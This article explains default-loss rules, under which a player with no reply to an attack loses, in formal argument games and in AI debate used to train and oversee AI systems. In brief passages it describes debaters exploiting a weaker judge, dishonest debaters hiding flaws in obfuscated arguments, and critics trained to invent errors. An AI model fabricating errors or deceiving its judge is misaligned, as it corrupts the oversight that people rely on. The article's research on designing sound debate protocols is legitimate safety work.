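# Default-loss rules for unanswered challenges in argument games and AI debate

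## Argument games, AI debate and the rule that a player without a reply loses

In an argument game, two players take turns attacking each other's arguments under fixed rules. Logicians and computer scientists use such games to work out which conclusions a set of conflicting arguments supports. Since 2018, AI researchers have studied a related game, AI debate, as a way to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check. In many of these games, the player who cannot answer the last attack loses.

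*Formalizing Practical Argumentation* (Prakken 1998), a set of lecture slides, gives a three-move example based on the O. J. Simpson murder case. The proponent, who defends the initial argument, says that the evidence about a glove proves Simpson guilty, assuming that nobody forged it. The opponent, who attacks that argument, replies that somebody did forge the evidence, because he was told so. The proponent answers that a police officer found the glove and that police officers generally do not forge evidence. If the opponent has no reply, his silence might mean that the evidence is genuine, or only that he has run out of things to say.

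A dispute is the whole exchange, from the initial argument to the last reply. Under Prakken's winning condition, a player wins if and only if the other player cannot move. This is a default-loss rule, meaning that a party loses because it gave no adequate reply, whether or not anyone has shown its claim to be false. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, traces the idea to an old saying about the last word. In his example, two speakers from warring countries argue over who is blocking negotiations. One complains that the other's government does not recognize his own. The other replies that the refusal is mutual. The first retorts that the other side has a terrorist government, and Dung awards him the last word if the exchange stops there, since a fourth remark could reverse the result.

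A player who loses one line of argument may also have another to try. In an example from Prakken's *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation* (2001), Paul says that his car is safer than Olga's because it has an airbag. Olga objects that newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause, and Paul counters with a scientific study, which he ranks above sporadic newspaper reports. Olga admits that his argument is stronger, but then objects that his car is still not safer because its top speed is much higher. Her admission is a concession, a move by which a player declares that it accepts the other side's claim, and it applies only to the airbag. Because one dispute covers so few of the possible lines of play, theorists of argument games look for a winning strategy, which is a plan of replies that wins against every line of play the other side can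 choose.

A default-loss rule awards the proponent both the line of argument where Olga conceded her point aloud and the one in the glove example, where the silent opponent accepted nothing.

### Why a player falls silent

A default-loss rule gives the right result when no reply exists. Caminada's *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics* describes a discussion that ends after two moves. The proponent puts forward an argument, the opponent produces a counterargument, and no available argument attacks that counterargument. No player, however skilled, could reply, so the loss reflects the arguments rather than the proponent's skill.

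At other times a reply exists but the player cannot find it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the paper that introduced AI debate, gives an example in which two debaters advise someone on a vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, and Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. Bob can answer that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If he did not know about the expedited service, he would have no reply and Alaska would win, even though the traveler could still get a passport in time for Bali.

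A player may fail to find a reply because it lacks the relevant facts or because the search is too laborious. Prakken notes that nobody can guarantee that a computer program will find an argument in reasonable time, or in some cases in any finite time. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, make a similar point about AI systems, that a debater may be unable to find a winning strategy even when one exists. A player can also have a good reply available and choose a bad one. Caminada therefore warns against reading a lost game as proof that the initial argument was unjustified, since the proponent may simply have played badly.

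Sometimes the rules leave no room for the reply. They may cap the number of turns or words, or refuse to count certain remarks as replies. In the vacation example, Irving and colleagues treat a change of argument as an admission of defeat. If Alice answers Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses even if Hawaii is the best of the three, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) limited one of their two AI debaters to 150 words so that it could not win by length alone, and they acknowledge that such a limit can keep a debater from saying enough. Courts exclude some arguments on purpose. Prakken points to civil procedures in which an argument that neither party stated is legally irrelevant, however good it might have been.

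A judge who sees only the transcript cannot tell these situations apart, because each shows an attack with no adequate reply. How much the judge can conclude from silence depends on how reliably the silent player would have answered if an answer existed. For example, if the judge considers a claim equally likely to be true or false, and the challenger never objects to a true claim but misses the flaw in a share *m* of false ones, then the probability that the claim is true after the challenger stays silent is 1/(1 + *m*). Under the same rule, silence from a challenger who misses one flaw in ten raises the probability from 50 percent to about 91 percent, while silence from one who misses nine in ten raises it only to about 53 percent.

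### Debate between AI systems

Irving and colleagues proposed debate for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. In its simplest version, two AI systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss. The judge may know far less than either debater, and in many experiments a smaller AI model replaces the human judge. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in such a game, a claim that Irving and colleagues present as something to test.

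AI debate differs from a debating contest in that researchers use the verdict to train the models. In ordinary supervised training, a person labels the correct answer and the model learns to reproduce it, whereas in debate, as Lechner and colleagues describe it, the person judges an argument between two models. The verdict becomes a reward, a number that the training algorithm uses to make the winner's behavior more likely and the loser's less likely. In the setup that Kenton and colleagues use at Google DeepMind, a model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, the same model in a second role criticizes it, and a weaker model reads both texts and votes eight times on whether the solution's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favor the solution, its writer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Nobody has to supply the right answer, so the method is attractive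 for problems where nobody knows it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes debate as a promising training method but counts debaters' ability to exploit a judge's weaknesses as an open problem.

Researchers have many names for the two sides, including Alice and Bob, generator and critic, and Proposer and Responder. From here on, the prover is the debater who puts forward an answer with supporting claims, and the critic is the debater who challenges them. Either may be an honest debater, one that argues for the answer it believes is true and states its real uncertainty. Here, "believes" means only that the system's own computation favors that answer.

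Most of the difficulty with unanswered challenges arises in recursive debate, where the debaters split a claim into subclaims, choose one to debate further, and repeat until they reach something the judge can decide. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates recursive debate with a large change to software. The prover has written the code, and the critic claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The prover defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The critic disputes one step, a call to an existing library, saying that the library does not behave as the prover claims. The prover cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. A person can check the version number in a minute without reading the rest of the code.

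Debate greatly reduces the number of claims that have to be checked. If each claim splits into ten subclaims and the splitting goes three levels deep, there are a thousand claims at the bottom, and the debate reaches only one of them. But this works only if someone steers toward the faulty claim. A critic that takes the wrong branch reaches a true statement and has nothing to say against it, even though the conclusion at the top is false.

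A language model can always produce more text, so a critic in such a debate is rarely silent. When it has no reply, it has nothing to say that meets the rules, which usually require a specific error in a specific step. The first proposal, by Irving and colleagues, already had a form of default loss, in which a side resigns and ends the debate once it no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind. In training, a bad default rule harms later debates too. If a critic loses whenever it admits that it found no error, it can earn a reward only by claiming to have found one, so training pushes it toward inventing errors.

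### Which mistakes each default risks

A good set of rules should be sound and complete. It is sound if a defender cannot win with a false or unjustified claim, and complete if the defender of a true or justified claim can always win. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) states both properties in terms of strategies: if the claim is correct, an honest prover can win whatever the critic does, and if it is incorrect, an honest critic can win with overwhelming probability whatever the prover does.

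These definitions pair "false" with "unjustified" because the two fields judge winning arguments by different standards. Prakken calls a protocol sound if every argument that wins under it has adequate support in what the parties said during the dispute. By that standard, the proponent in the glove example may deserve to win even if an officer did forge the evidence, since nobody brought up anything to show it. AI debate needs a stricter standard because its purpose is to train systems to give correct answers, so a wrong answer is a failure even if it is well supported.

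When the critic says nothing useful, the rules can count this against the critic or against the prover. The table shows what happens under each default.

| | Critic gives an adequate answer | Critic is silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** | The answer only appears adequate. The judge may make a mistake, but no default is involved. | If silence counts against the critic, the true claim wins. If it counts against the prover, the true claim loses, and completeness fails. |
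| **Claim is false** | The critic has exposed the flaw and the false claim loses. No default is involved. | If silence counts against the critic, the false claim wins, and soundness fails. If it counts against the prover, the false claim loses. |

The choice of default matters only in the right-hand column, where each option prevents one error but allows the other. Making the critic lose protects true claims from critics who cast doubt without showing anything, but it also lets through every false claim whose flaw the critic misses. Making the prover lose stops those false claims, but it also rejects any true claim that the prover cannot support to the standard the rules require. In the older form of recursive debate, a critic that could not find the flaw lost, even if it knew that one existed, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol in which the critic's side wins if neither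 player can locate a flaw.

The first default can do harm because critics are sometimes silent even when a reply exists, the case in the bottom right cell of the table. Barnes and Christiano found such cases in *Debate update*, which studied debates between people over physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, in which neither debater can locate the faulty step, though both know the conclusion is false. The honest debater can truthfully say only that any given step has a small chance of being wrong. Under some rules, a critic loses if it knows a conclusion is false but cannot say where the argument for it fails. The question is whether an honest debater should have to concede in that position.

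## Why a player with no move loses in formal argument games

For some formal argument games, logicians can prove that the player without a reply deserves to lose. The proofs apply to the argumentation framework, a model that Dung introduced in 1995. A framework is a set of arguments and a relation that records which arguments attack which. The model ignores the content of the arguments, so one can draw a framework with points for arguments and arrows for attacks. In the dispute between the speakers from warring countries, the complaint about recognition and the reply that the refusal is mutual attack each other. The remark about a terrorist government attacks the reply, and nothing attacks that remark.

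Dung uses the attacks to work out which arguments a cautious reasoner should accept. A set of arguments defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. Even the empty set defends an argument with no attackers. The reasoner first accepts every argument with no attackers, then adds every argument that the accepted ones defend, and continues until a round adds nothing new. Dung calls the result the grounded extension. If *F*(*S*) stands for all the arguments that a set *S* defends, the grounded extension is the smallest set for which *F*(*S*) = *S*. In the negotiation example, the remark about a terrorist government enters in the first round. It attacks the reply, which is the only attacker of the original complaint, so the complaint enters in the second round and the reply never enters.

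Each argument is then labelled "in" if it belongs to the grounded extension, "out" if a member of the grounded extension attacks it, and "undecided" otherwise.

### The grounded game

The lecture slides by Prakken give the rules of a game that tests whether an argument is in the grounded extension. Caminada, in *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, calls it the Standard Grounded Game and leaves out the fourth of these rules:

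- The proponent begins with the argument it wants to defend, and the players then take turns.
- Each later move is an argument that attacks the argument just played.
- The proponent may not play the same argument twice, but the opponent may.
- The proponent's attacks must be strict, meaning that the argument under attack does not attack back.
- A player with no legal move loses.

Take a framework with six arguments, in which each arrow is an attack:

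*d* → *b* → *a* ← *c* ← *e* ← *f*

Nothing attacks *d* or *f*, so they enter the grounded extension first. Then *c* enters, because *f* attacks *c*'s only attacker. Since *c* attacks *a*, the argument *a* is out.

Suppose the proponent defends *a* anyway. If the opponent attacks with *b*, the proponent answers with *d* and wins, since nothing attacks *d*. If the opponent attacks with *c*, the proponent can only answer with *e*, the opponent plays *f*, and the proponent has no reply. The proponent can therefore win a dispute about *a* only if the opponent chooses *b*, so it has no winning strategy.

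If we delete *f*, nothing attacks *e*. The proponent can then answer *b* with *d* and *c* with *e*, so it wins whether the opponent plays *b* or *c*. The grounded extension changes to match, with *d* and *e* entering in the first round and *a* in the second.

A winning strategy for the proponent is thus a tree. Each of the proponent's arguments branches to every possible attacker, and each of the opponent's arguments is followed by one reply. The proponent must be able to answer every attack, so the opponent needs only one that the proponent cannot answer.

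A single won dispute can be very weak evidence. In one of Caminada's examples, the proponent defends an argument *F*, the opponent attacks it with *B*, and the proponent wins by answering with *A*, which has no attackers. But *A* also attacks *F*, so the opponent could have won at once by playing *A*. A lost dispute can mislead too. In the framework without *f*, suppose *g* also attacks *b*, and an unattacked argument *h* attacks *g*. A proponent that answers *b* with *g* loses to *h*, although answering with *d* would have won.

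### Why the losing rule is sound and complete here

The proponent has a winning strategy for an argument exactly when the argument is in the grounded extension, so the game is sound and complete.

The proof of completeness is an induction on the round in which an argument entered the extension. An argument from round 1 has no attackers, so the opponent cannot reply and the proponent wins immediately. Suppose the proponent can win with any argument from rounds 1 to *n*, and let *p* be an argument from round *n* + 1. Whatever attacker *q* the opponent plays, some argument *r* from rounds 1 to *n* attacks *q*, because otherwise *p* could not have entered in round *n* + 1. The proponent plays *r* and, by assumption, can win from there. Each argument the proponent plays comes from an earlier round than its previous one, so the proponent never needs to repeat an argument.

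The same reasoning shows that the strictness rule does not put the proponent at a disadvantage. Suppose the proponent always picks the reply *r* from the earliest possible round. If *q* attacked *r* back, an argument from a still earlier round would have to attack *q*, and the proponent would have picked that one. Prakken notes in *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning* that the game gives the same result without the strictness rule.

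For soundness, suppose an argument *p* is outside the grounded extension. It has an attacker that no member of the extension attacks, since otherwise the extension would defend *p* and so contain it. The opponent plays that attacker. Any reply the proponent can make is also outside the extension, so the opponent can respond the same way. The opponent therefore always has a move, and the proponent has no winning strategy. If the framework is finite, the proponent eventually runs out of arguments it has not used and loses.

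Both halves of the proof assume that a player who needs an attacker will play one if it exists. For this to hold, players must know every argument and every attack, which real debaters rarely do, and must choose the best move each time. Under those conditions, a player has no reply only when the framework contains none or when an earlier choice had already lost the game.

The size of the framework matters less. In a finite framework, every dispute ends with a loser. For infinite frameworks, Prakken still claims soundness, but claims completeness only if each argument has finitely many attackers. Dung shows that the function *F* is continuous under that condition, so every member of the grounded extension enters in some finite-numbered round. If an argument has infinitely many attackers, the replies to them may be spread over infinitely many rounds, and the argument then enters only after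 all of them.

### A game that ends in a concession

In the Standard Grounded Game, the opponent can lose without ever saying that it accepts an argument. The Grounded Discussion Game, which Caminada also describes, requires a losing opponent to concede explicitly. The proponent claims that an argument has to be the case, and the opponent answers that one of that argument's attackers can be the case. Once the opponent has conceded an argument, it must retract any attacker which that argument attacks. Once it has retracted every attacker of one of the proponent's arguments, it must concede that argument. The proponent wins if the opponent concedes the main argument, and otherwise the opponent wins.

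In the framework without *f*, the proponent claims *a*, the opponent raises *b*, and the proponent answers with *d*. Since *d* has no attackers, the opponent must concede *d* and retract *b*. It then raises *c*, and the proponent answers with *e*. The opponent must concede *e* and retract *c*. It has now retracted both attackers of *a*, so it must also concede *a*. With *f* included, the opponent can raise *c* and answer *e* with *f*. The proponent then has no move, so the discussion ends without a concession and the opponent wins.

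Here, the proponent proves that the argument is in the grounded extension by winning a single discussion, because the opponent has withdrawn every objection along the way. Caminada says that the proponent has the burden of proof, while the opponent only has to cast enough doubt. Yet the opponent must concede *d* just because it has no attack on *d*. This is fair only because the framework lists every attack. If the list could be incomplete, the opponent might have good reason to doubt *d* without being able to name an attacker, and the rules would still make it concede.

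### Two arguments that attack each other

The six-argument example contains no loops. A standard example of a loop concerns Richard Nixon, who was both a Republican and a Quaker. One argument, *x*, is that he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican. The other, *y*, is that he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. Each attacks the other, so neither can enter in the first round. The grounded extension is therefore empty, and both arguments are undecided.

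Suppose *x* and *y* attack each other and nothing else attacks either. In the grounded game, if the proponent starts with *x* and the opponent replies with *y*, the proponent's only possible answer is to repeat *x*. The ban on repetition forbids this, and so does the strictness rule, because *y* attacks *x* back. The proponent therefore loses, and a proponent who starts with *y* loses to *x* in the same way. Yet neither argument is out, because no accepted argument attacks either of them.

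The proponent thus loses with both *a* in the six-argument framework and *x* here, although only *a* has an accepted attacker. Playing the game again for each attacker distinguishes the two cases, since an argument is out exactly when at least one of its attackers is in. The proponent of *c* has a winning strategy, because *f* answers *e*, so *a* is out. The proponent of *y* has no winning strategy, so *x* is undecided. A proponent that loses the grounded game under perfect play has failed to show that everyone must accept its argument. To show that the argument is out, the opponent still has to win a separate game as the proponent of one of its attackers.

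Without a rule about repetition, the players could exchange *x* and *y* forever. The grounded game resolves this against the proponent because the proponent has the burden of proof, and a circular argument cannot establish a claim. Loops also cause trouble for programs that search for such proofs. According to *ω-Groundedness of argumentation and completeness of grounded dialectical proof procedures*, these procedures are sound but in general not complete in assumption-based argumentation, a related formalism, because some loops never terminate.

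### Changing who may repeat

A less cautious reasoner might ask whether an argument can be part of some reasonable position, even if nobody has to accept it. A set of arguments is admissible if its members do not attack one another and the set defends each of them. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. The Nixon example has two preferred extensions, one containing only *x* and the other only *y*. A credulous reasoner regards an argument as acceptable if it belongs to at least one preferred extension.

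Prakken proposes the credulous standard for choosing actions and the grounded standard for beliefs. In his example, John wants to finish a paper on Friday but has promised to give a talk in a distant town on the same day, and he cannot work in a car or on a bus. If he has no reason to prefer one aim over the other, he may choose either. Then Bob tells him about a train on which he could work. Mary warns him that the railways will be on strike, but Bob disputes this, and John trusts both friends equally. Prakken thinks it would be irrational for John to plan on taking the train merely because one reasonable position is that it will run.

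*Credulous and Sceptical Argument Games for Preferred Semantics* (Vreeswijk and Prakken, 2000) introduced a game for the credulous standard. *An Argument Game for Stable Semantics* (Caminada and Wu, 2008) restates it in a slightly simpler form. As in the grounded game, a player without a move loses, but most of the other rules differ.

| | Grounded game | Credulous preferred game |
|---|---|---|
| **Proponent's repetitions** | It may not repeat its own arguments. | It may repeat its own arguments but may not use the opponent's. |
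| **Opponent's repetitions** | It may repeat its own arguments. | It may not repeat its own arguments, and it wins if it can use one of the proponent's. |
| **What the opponent may attack** | The proponent's last argument | Any argument the proponent has played |
| **Player without a move** | Loses | Loses |

In the Nixon example, the proponent plays *x*, the opponent plays *y*, and the proponent is now allowed to play *x* again. The only attacker of *x* is *y*, which the opponent has already used, so the opponent has no move and loses. The proponent of *y* wins in the same way. The proponent of either argument therefore loses the grounded game and wins the preferred game, although in both games a player without a move loses.

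Caminada and Wu explain the new repetition rules by treating the opponent's moves as questions. When the opponent plays *y*, it asks on what grounds the proponent rejects *y*. There is no point in letting the opponent repeat a question, because it would get the same answer. The proponent, however, may need to give the same answer to different questions. The proponent may not play an argument that the opponent has already used, because it would be accepting something that its own position requires it to reject.

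The opponent wins by exposing a contradiction. Suppose that *A* and *B* attack each other and that both attack *C*. The proponent plays *C*, the opponent attacks with *A*, and the proponent has to answer with *B*. The opponent then attacks *C* with *B*. The proponent loses because it has relied on *B*, which it must reject to keep *C*. Caminada compares this to Socratic questioning and to cross-examination in court.

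A single win for the proponent proves that the disputed argument belongs to a preferred extension, because the opponent can return to any earlier argument. When the opponent runs out of moves, it has raised every attacker of every argument the proponent played, and the proponent has answered each one. No argument appears on both sides, because the opponent would have won if one did. The proponent's arguments therefore form an admissible set. Conversely, if the disputed argument belongs to an admissible set, the proponent can win by playing only members of that set. The opponent can then only play arguments that the set attacks, so the proponent always has an answer. Since the opponent cannot repeat itself, it eventually runs out of moves in a finite framework.

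In the grounded game, an opponent that takes the wrong branch has to follow it to the end, so having no move shows only that it can't answer the last argument played. Having no move is more informative in the preferred game, where the opponent can go back and runs out of moves only after trying every attack on the whole position.

### Endless play as a draw

A proponent that can only repeat itself loses the grounded game, but in the preferred game it can win the Nixon example that way. A third option is to let the players go on and call the result a draw. *The Skeptic's Argumentation Game* (Bowers, Xia and Ludäscher, 2024) proposed a game that works this way. It grew out of the similar Defeatist's Game, which *Games, Queries, and Argumentation Frameworks* (Ludäscher, Bowers and Xia, 2023) described.

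The game reverses the usual roles. The Skeptic moves first, claiming that an argument is out and naming one of its attackers. The Optimist, who claims that the argument is in, replies with an attacker of that attacker, and the players continue in turn. Both may repeat arguments freely. A player without a move loses, and a dispute that never ends is a draw.

In the six-argument framework, suppose the game starts from *a*. The Skeptic plays *c*, the Optimist replies with *e*, and the Skeptic replies with *f*. The Optimist has no move, so the Skeptic wins and *a* is out. Without *f*, the Optimist can answer both *b* and *c* with unattacked arguments, so the Skeptic loses and *a* is in. In the Nixon example, a game starting from *x* alternates between *y* and *x* forever, so it is a draw and *x* is undecided. With best play on both sides, a Skeptic win, an Optimist win and a draw correspond exactly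 to the labels out, in and undecided.

Nobody has to play forever to discover a draw. One can work backward from the ends of the graph, using two rules:

- The player to move loses if it has no moves, or if every move leads to a position from which the other player wins.
- The player to move wins if at least one move leads to a position from which the other player loses.

Once these rules can label no more positions, the remaining positions are draws. In the six-argument framework, the player to move loses from *d* and *f*, wins from *b* and *e*, loses from *c*, and wins from *a*. In the Nixon example, neither rule applies because the results for *x* and *y* depend on each other.

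As in the grounded game, a single dispute proves little if someone plays badly. Ludäscher and colleagues describe a position with three possible moves, of which one wins, one loses, and one leads into a loop where the best result is a draw. A player who chooses the loop gets a draw even though the argument is decided.

The grounded game in effect counts every draw in the Skeptic's game as a loss for the proponent, who has no winning strategy there for any undecided argument. The preferred game counts a draw as a win only if the proponent can keep answering without contradicting itself. When *A* and *B* attack each other and both attack *C*, for example, *C* is undecided and the Skeptic's game ends in a draw, but the proponent of *C* loses the preferred game because it has to contradict itself.

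The Skeptic's game is the most lenient of the three for a player that can neither refute the other side nor establish its own claim. Such a player can avoid losing as long as it keeps the exchange going. But it needs an argument for each turn, so a player that has doubts but no argument loses, as it does in the other two games.

### Opponents who must defend their objections

In the preferred game, the proponent has to be consistent, while the opponent may raise objections that contradict each other. Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026) argue in *Tenability and Weak Semantics* that this can be unfair. In their example, Miss Scarlett says that she was not at the scene of a crime. Two hostile witnesses claim to have seen her at different exits at the same time. She has a witness to rebut each of them, but her two witnesses also contradict each other. In the preferred game, the opponent can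 use both hostile witnesses in turn, so she needs both of her own, contradicts herself and loses, even though no consistent case against her would succeed.

Andrews and colleagues call an argument tenable if its defender can maintain it against every consistent line of attack, using a different answer for each if necessary. In their games, each move is a set of arguments instead of a single one. Neither player's set may contain arguments that attack each other, and each player must keep everything it has already played. Under these rules, the opponent has to choose between the two hostile witnesses, and Miss Scarlett can then call whichever of her own witnesses rebuts that one.

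In every version, the opponent must make an attack that the proponent's current set does not counterattack. The last player to make a legal move wins. Because the opponent needs a new attack each turn, play can go on forever only if the framework is infinite. In that case the proponent wins, because it answers every attack the opponent makes.

The versions differ in what the opponent must do with its old objections. Under the rules for what Andrews and colleagues call strong tenability, the opponent can abandon them. In one of their examples, the opponent attacks *a* with *b*₁, and the proponent answers with *c*₁, which attacks *b*₁. The opponent then drops *b*₁ and raises a new objection, *b*₃. The proponent cannot answer *b*₃ without contradicting what it has already said, so it has no move and loses. The proponent also loses if it answers *b*₁ with the other available argument, *c*₂.

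Under the rules for plain tenability, the opponent may not leave *b*₁ undefended. The opponent's set of arguments must counterattack every proponent argument that attacks it, and must also contain an attack that the proponent has not countered. The opponent therefore cannot play *b*₃ while *b*₁ stands refuted. The proponent has a winning strategy for *a* in this version, although the arguments and attacks are the same. Andrews and colleagues justify the stricter rule by saying that a rational person may ignore objections that whoever raised them will not defend. Strong tenability is so named because the proponent must withstand an opponent with fewer duties, so every strongly tenable argument is also tenable.

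The Nixon example shows how far these games favor the proponent. If the proponent plays *x*, the opponent cannot legally reply with *y*, because *x* already attacks *y*. The opponent therefore has no opening move, and *x* wins at once. If the proponent had started with *y* instead, *y* would have won the same way. Andrews and colleagues accept this because they want to model whether a position is plausible, a weaker standard than proof. The opponent has to produce a stronger argument, while the proponent only has to hold its position. They suggest that such rules suit situations in which people keep their current view until a challenger gives them a good enough reason to abandon it.

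Requiring the opponent to defend its objections can also protect a bad argument if the rules limit how much the opponent can say in one turn. In another example, the opponent can refute *a* by playing *b*₁ and *b*₂ together, but it loses if the rules allow only one new argument per turn. Suppose it starts with *b*₁ and the proponent answers with *c*₁. The opponent could defend *b*₁ with *c*₂, but that would remove the threat from *b*₂ and leave the opponent with no uncountered attack. Under the rules for strong tenability, a limit of one new argument per turn never changes which side has a winning strategy.

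These results all assume best play, which can be much harder to find in some games than in others. For the grounded game, a computer can build the grounded extension round by round, and a finite framework needs at most as many rounds as it has arguments. Andrews and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of arguments is tenable in a finite framework is PSPACE-complete. That makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method that works in every case.

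## When a reply exists but the player cannot find it

The proofs for the grounded game assume that both players know every argument and every attack. Without that assumption, a player may fail to reply even though a good reply exists, and the consequences depend on the rules.

### Running out of moves, passing and conceding

A player in the grounded game stops when the framework contains no legal reply. This rarely happens once players can bring in new information. Prakken (2005) points out in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* that a player can consult a database, ask someone for advice or learn from the other side, so in theory it can always find another argument. A stubborn player can also keep questioning the premises of every new argument. Many games therefore let a player stop earlier, by conceding or by passing, which means making no further reply.

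A concession creates a commitment, a public position that the player must then stand by. Commitments need not match beliefs. In an example from *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006), a defendant pleads innocent although he knows he is guilty. The paper also separates pure persuasion from conflict resolution. In two-player pure persuasion, the proponent wins only when the opponent accepts the claim, and the opponent wins only when the proponent withdraws it. In conflict resolution, a player can lose without changing position, as when a court convicts a suspect who maintains his innocence to the end. Games with a default-loss rule fall under conflict resolution, since the loser may have accepted nothing.

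Some rules treat silence as a concession. In Mackenzie's 1979 system, a claim commits the hearer as well as the speaker, and the hearer can end that commitment only by challenging the claim. If Wilma makes a claim and Bob changes the subject, Bob is now committed to her claim too. Mackenzie did not define a winner, so Bob concedes that claim but does not lose the game.

The game in Caminada and Podlaszewski's *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue* uses similar moves but, like the Grounded Discussion Game, requires the opponent to concede explicitly. The opponent concedes only when it must, and otherwise asks why. Suppose *A* and *B* attack each other and the proponent claims *A*. Its only reason for rejecting *B* is *A* itself, which the rules don't let it use because the opponent has not yet accepted *A*. The proponent therefore has no move and loses without ever withdrawing its claim.

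A player may also forfeit while it still has something to say. In *PACCART*, Di Scala and Yolum (2023) built a software agent that argues on a user's behalf about whether to share content such as a group photo. The agent forfeits if it cannot add to the dispute, but it may also forfeit to protect its user's privacy. It sorts its arguments into levels, from least to most private, and when it uses up one level, it has only a fixed probability of moving to the next. With four levels and a probability of 75 percent, it has about a 42 percent chance of being willing to use the last level. The other side cannot tell from a forfeit whether the agent ran out of arguments or withheld a winning one.

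### An unanswered attack as a provisional loss

Prakken's 2005 framework lets a player leave an attack unanswered and come back to it later. After the opening move, every move replies to an earlier move by the other player, not necessarily the latest, by either attacking it or surrendering to it.

| Move | Replies that attack it | Replies that surrender to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim *p*** | Ask why *p* | Concede *p* |
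| **Ask why *p*** | Give an argument for *p* | Retract *p* |
| **Give an argument** | Ask why a premise holds, or give a counterargument that defeats the argument | Concede a premise or the conclusion |
| **Concede or retract** | None | None |

A claim, question or argument is "in" if nobody has attacked it or if every attack on it is "out". It is also in if the other player has surrendered to it, which for an argument means conceding its conclusion. Otherwise it is out. The proponent is winning whenever its opening move is in, so the game has a current winner at every stage.

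In a version of the dispute about Paul's car, Paul claims that the car is safe and Olga asks why. Olga is now winning, because Paul has not yet answered her question. Paul says the car has an airbag, which puts him ahead. Olga cites newspaper reports about airbags, and Paul replies that newspapers are unreliable about technology. Olga leaves that reply unanswered and instead objects to the airbag argument by pointing to the car's high top speed. If they stop there, Paul loses, although he has conceded nothing about the car's speed. If he answers the objection before they stop, he regains the lead.

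Prakken introduced the running verdict because players who lose only by conceding can avoid defeat by arguing until the other side gets tired and agrees to stop. In his framework, such a player is losing as long as a decisive attack remains unanswered.

Conceding has a more lasting effect than silence, because a player who concedes a point may not attack it later. A player who doubts a claim but has no argument against it therefore does better to leave it unanswered than to concede it.

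The freedom to return to earlier moves also matters because a reply may become available only during the exchange. Suppose the proponent plays *A*, the opponent attacks it with *B*, and the proponent answers with *C*. The premises of *A* and *C* together might support a new argument *D* that defeats *A*. The opponent could not have built *D* from the proponent's statements before hearing *C*. But if the rules allow only one reply to each move, the opponent has already used its reply to *A* and can never play *D*.

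Prakken proves that, under three conditions, the proponent is winning exactly when the premises that survived questioning justify its claim. The dialogue must be finite, neither player may have surrendered anything, and the players must have stated every relevant counterargument that can be built from what they have said. Prakken calls the last condition a strong one, and notes that a player can lose by failing to state an available counterargument. Even when all three conditions hold, a fact that neither player mentioned has no effect on the winner.

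### Choosing what to reveal

Sometimes a player lacks a reply because the other side has not yet said enough. *Strategic Argumentation* (Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, 2021) gives an example in which a murder suspect is questioned. The accuser says that investigators found the suspect's ID card near the scene, and the suspect answers that someone had stolen it. The accuser says that only the suspect was near the scene at the time, and the suspect replies that he was at facility A. Facility A admits nobody without an ID card, so the accuser can now refute the claim that the card was stolen. Even if the accuser had known this entry rule from the start, they could not have used it until the suspect mentioned the facility.

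Governatori and colleagues use the term "strategic argumentation" for the problem of deciding what to disclose. In the games they study, the players share some knowledge, and each holds private arguments or the rules for building them. On its turn, a player reveals some of its private material, which the other player may then use. The proponent must make the shared material support its claim. In the symmetric version, the opponent must make it support the opposite claim, while in the asymmetric version the opponent only has to prevent the proponent's claim from following. A player that cannot meet its goal passes, which counts as admitting defeat.

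Revealing more is not always better. Suppose both players know the facts *a*, *d* and *f*, the proponent wants to establish *b*, and the players hold these private rules, where an arrow means "usually implies":

- Proponent: *a* → *b*; *d* → *c*; *c* → *b*
- Opponent: *c* → *e*; *e* and *f* → not *b*

If the proponent reveals only *a* → *b*, it establishes *b*. The opponent cannot derive *c*, so it cannot reply. If the proponent reveals all three rules, the opponent can derive *c*, then *e*, and then "not *b*". Nothing ranks *b* above "not *b*" or the reverse, so the logic supports neither, which is enough for the opponent to win the asymmetric game.

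Revealing too little can also let the opponent reply. Suppose the players hold these rules instead:

- Proponent: *a* → *b*; *d* → not *c*
- Opponent: *f* → *c*; *c* and *d* → not *b*

If the proponent reveals only *a* → *b*, the opponent can use both of its rules to block *b*. If the proponent reveals both of its rules at once, the opponent can no longer establish *c* and has no successful reply.

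### How hard it is to find a move

*Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2014) formalizes the question a player faces on each turn as a decision problem. The input is the known facts, the shared rules, a ranking of which rules override others, and the player's private rules. After the opening turn, the facts and shared rules support the other side's claim. The problem is to decide whether the player can reveal some set of its private rules that would make its own claim follow instead.

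A computer can check one proposed set quickly, in time proportional to the size of the rule base. The difficulty is the number of sets. Ten private rules give 1,024 possible sets, and fifty give about 1.1 quadrillion. At a million sets per second, a program would take almost 36 years to check all the sets for fifty rules.

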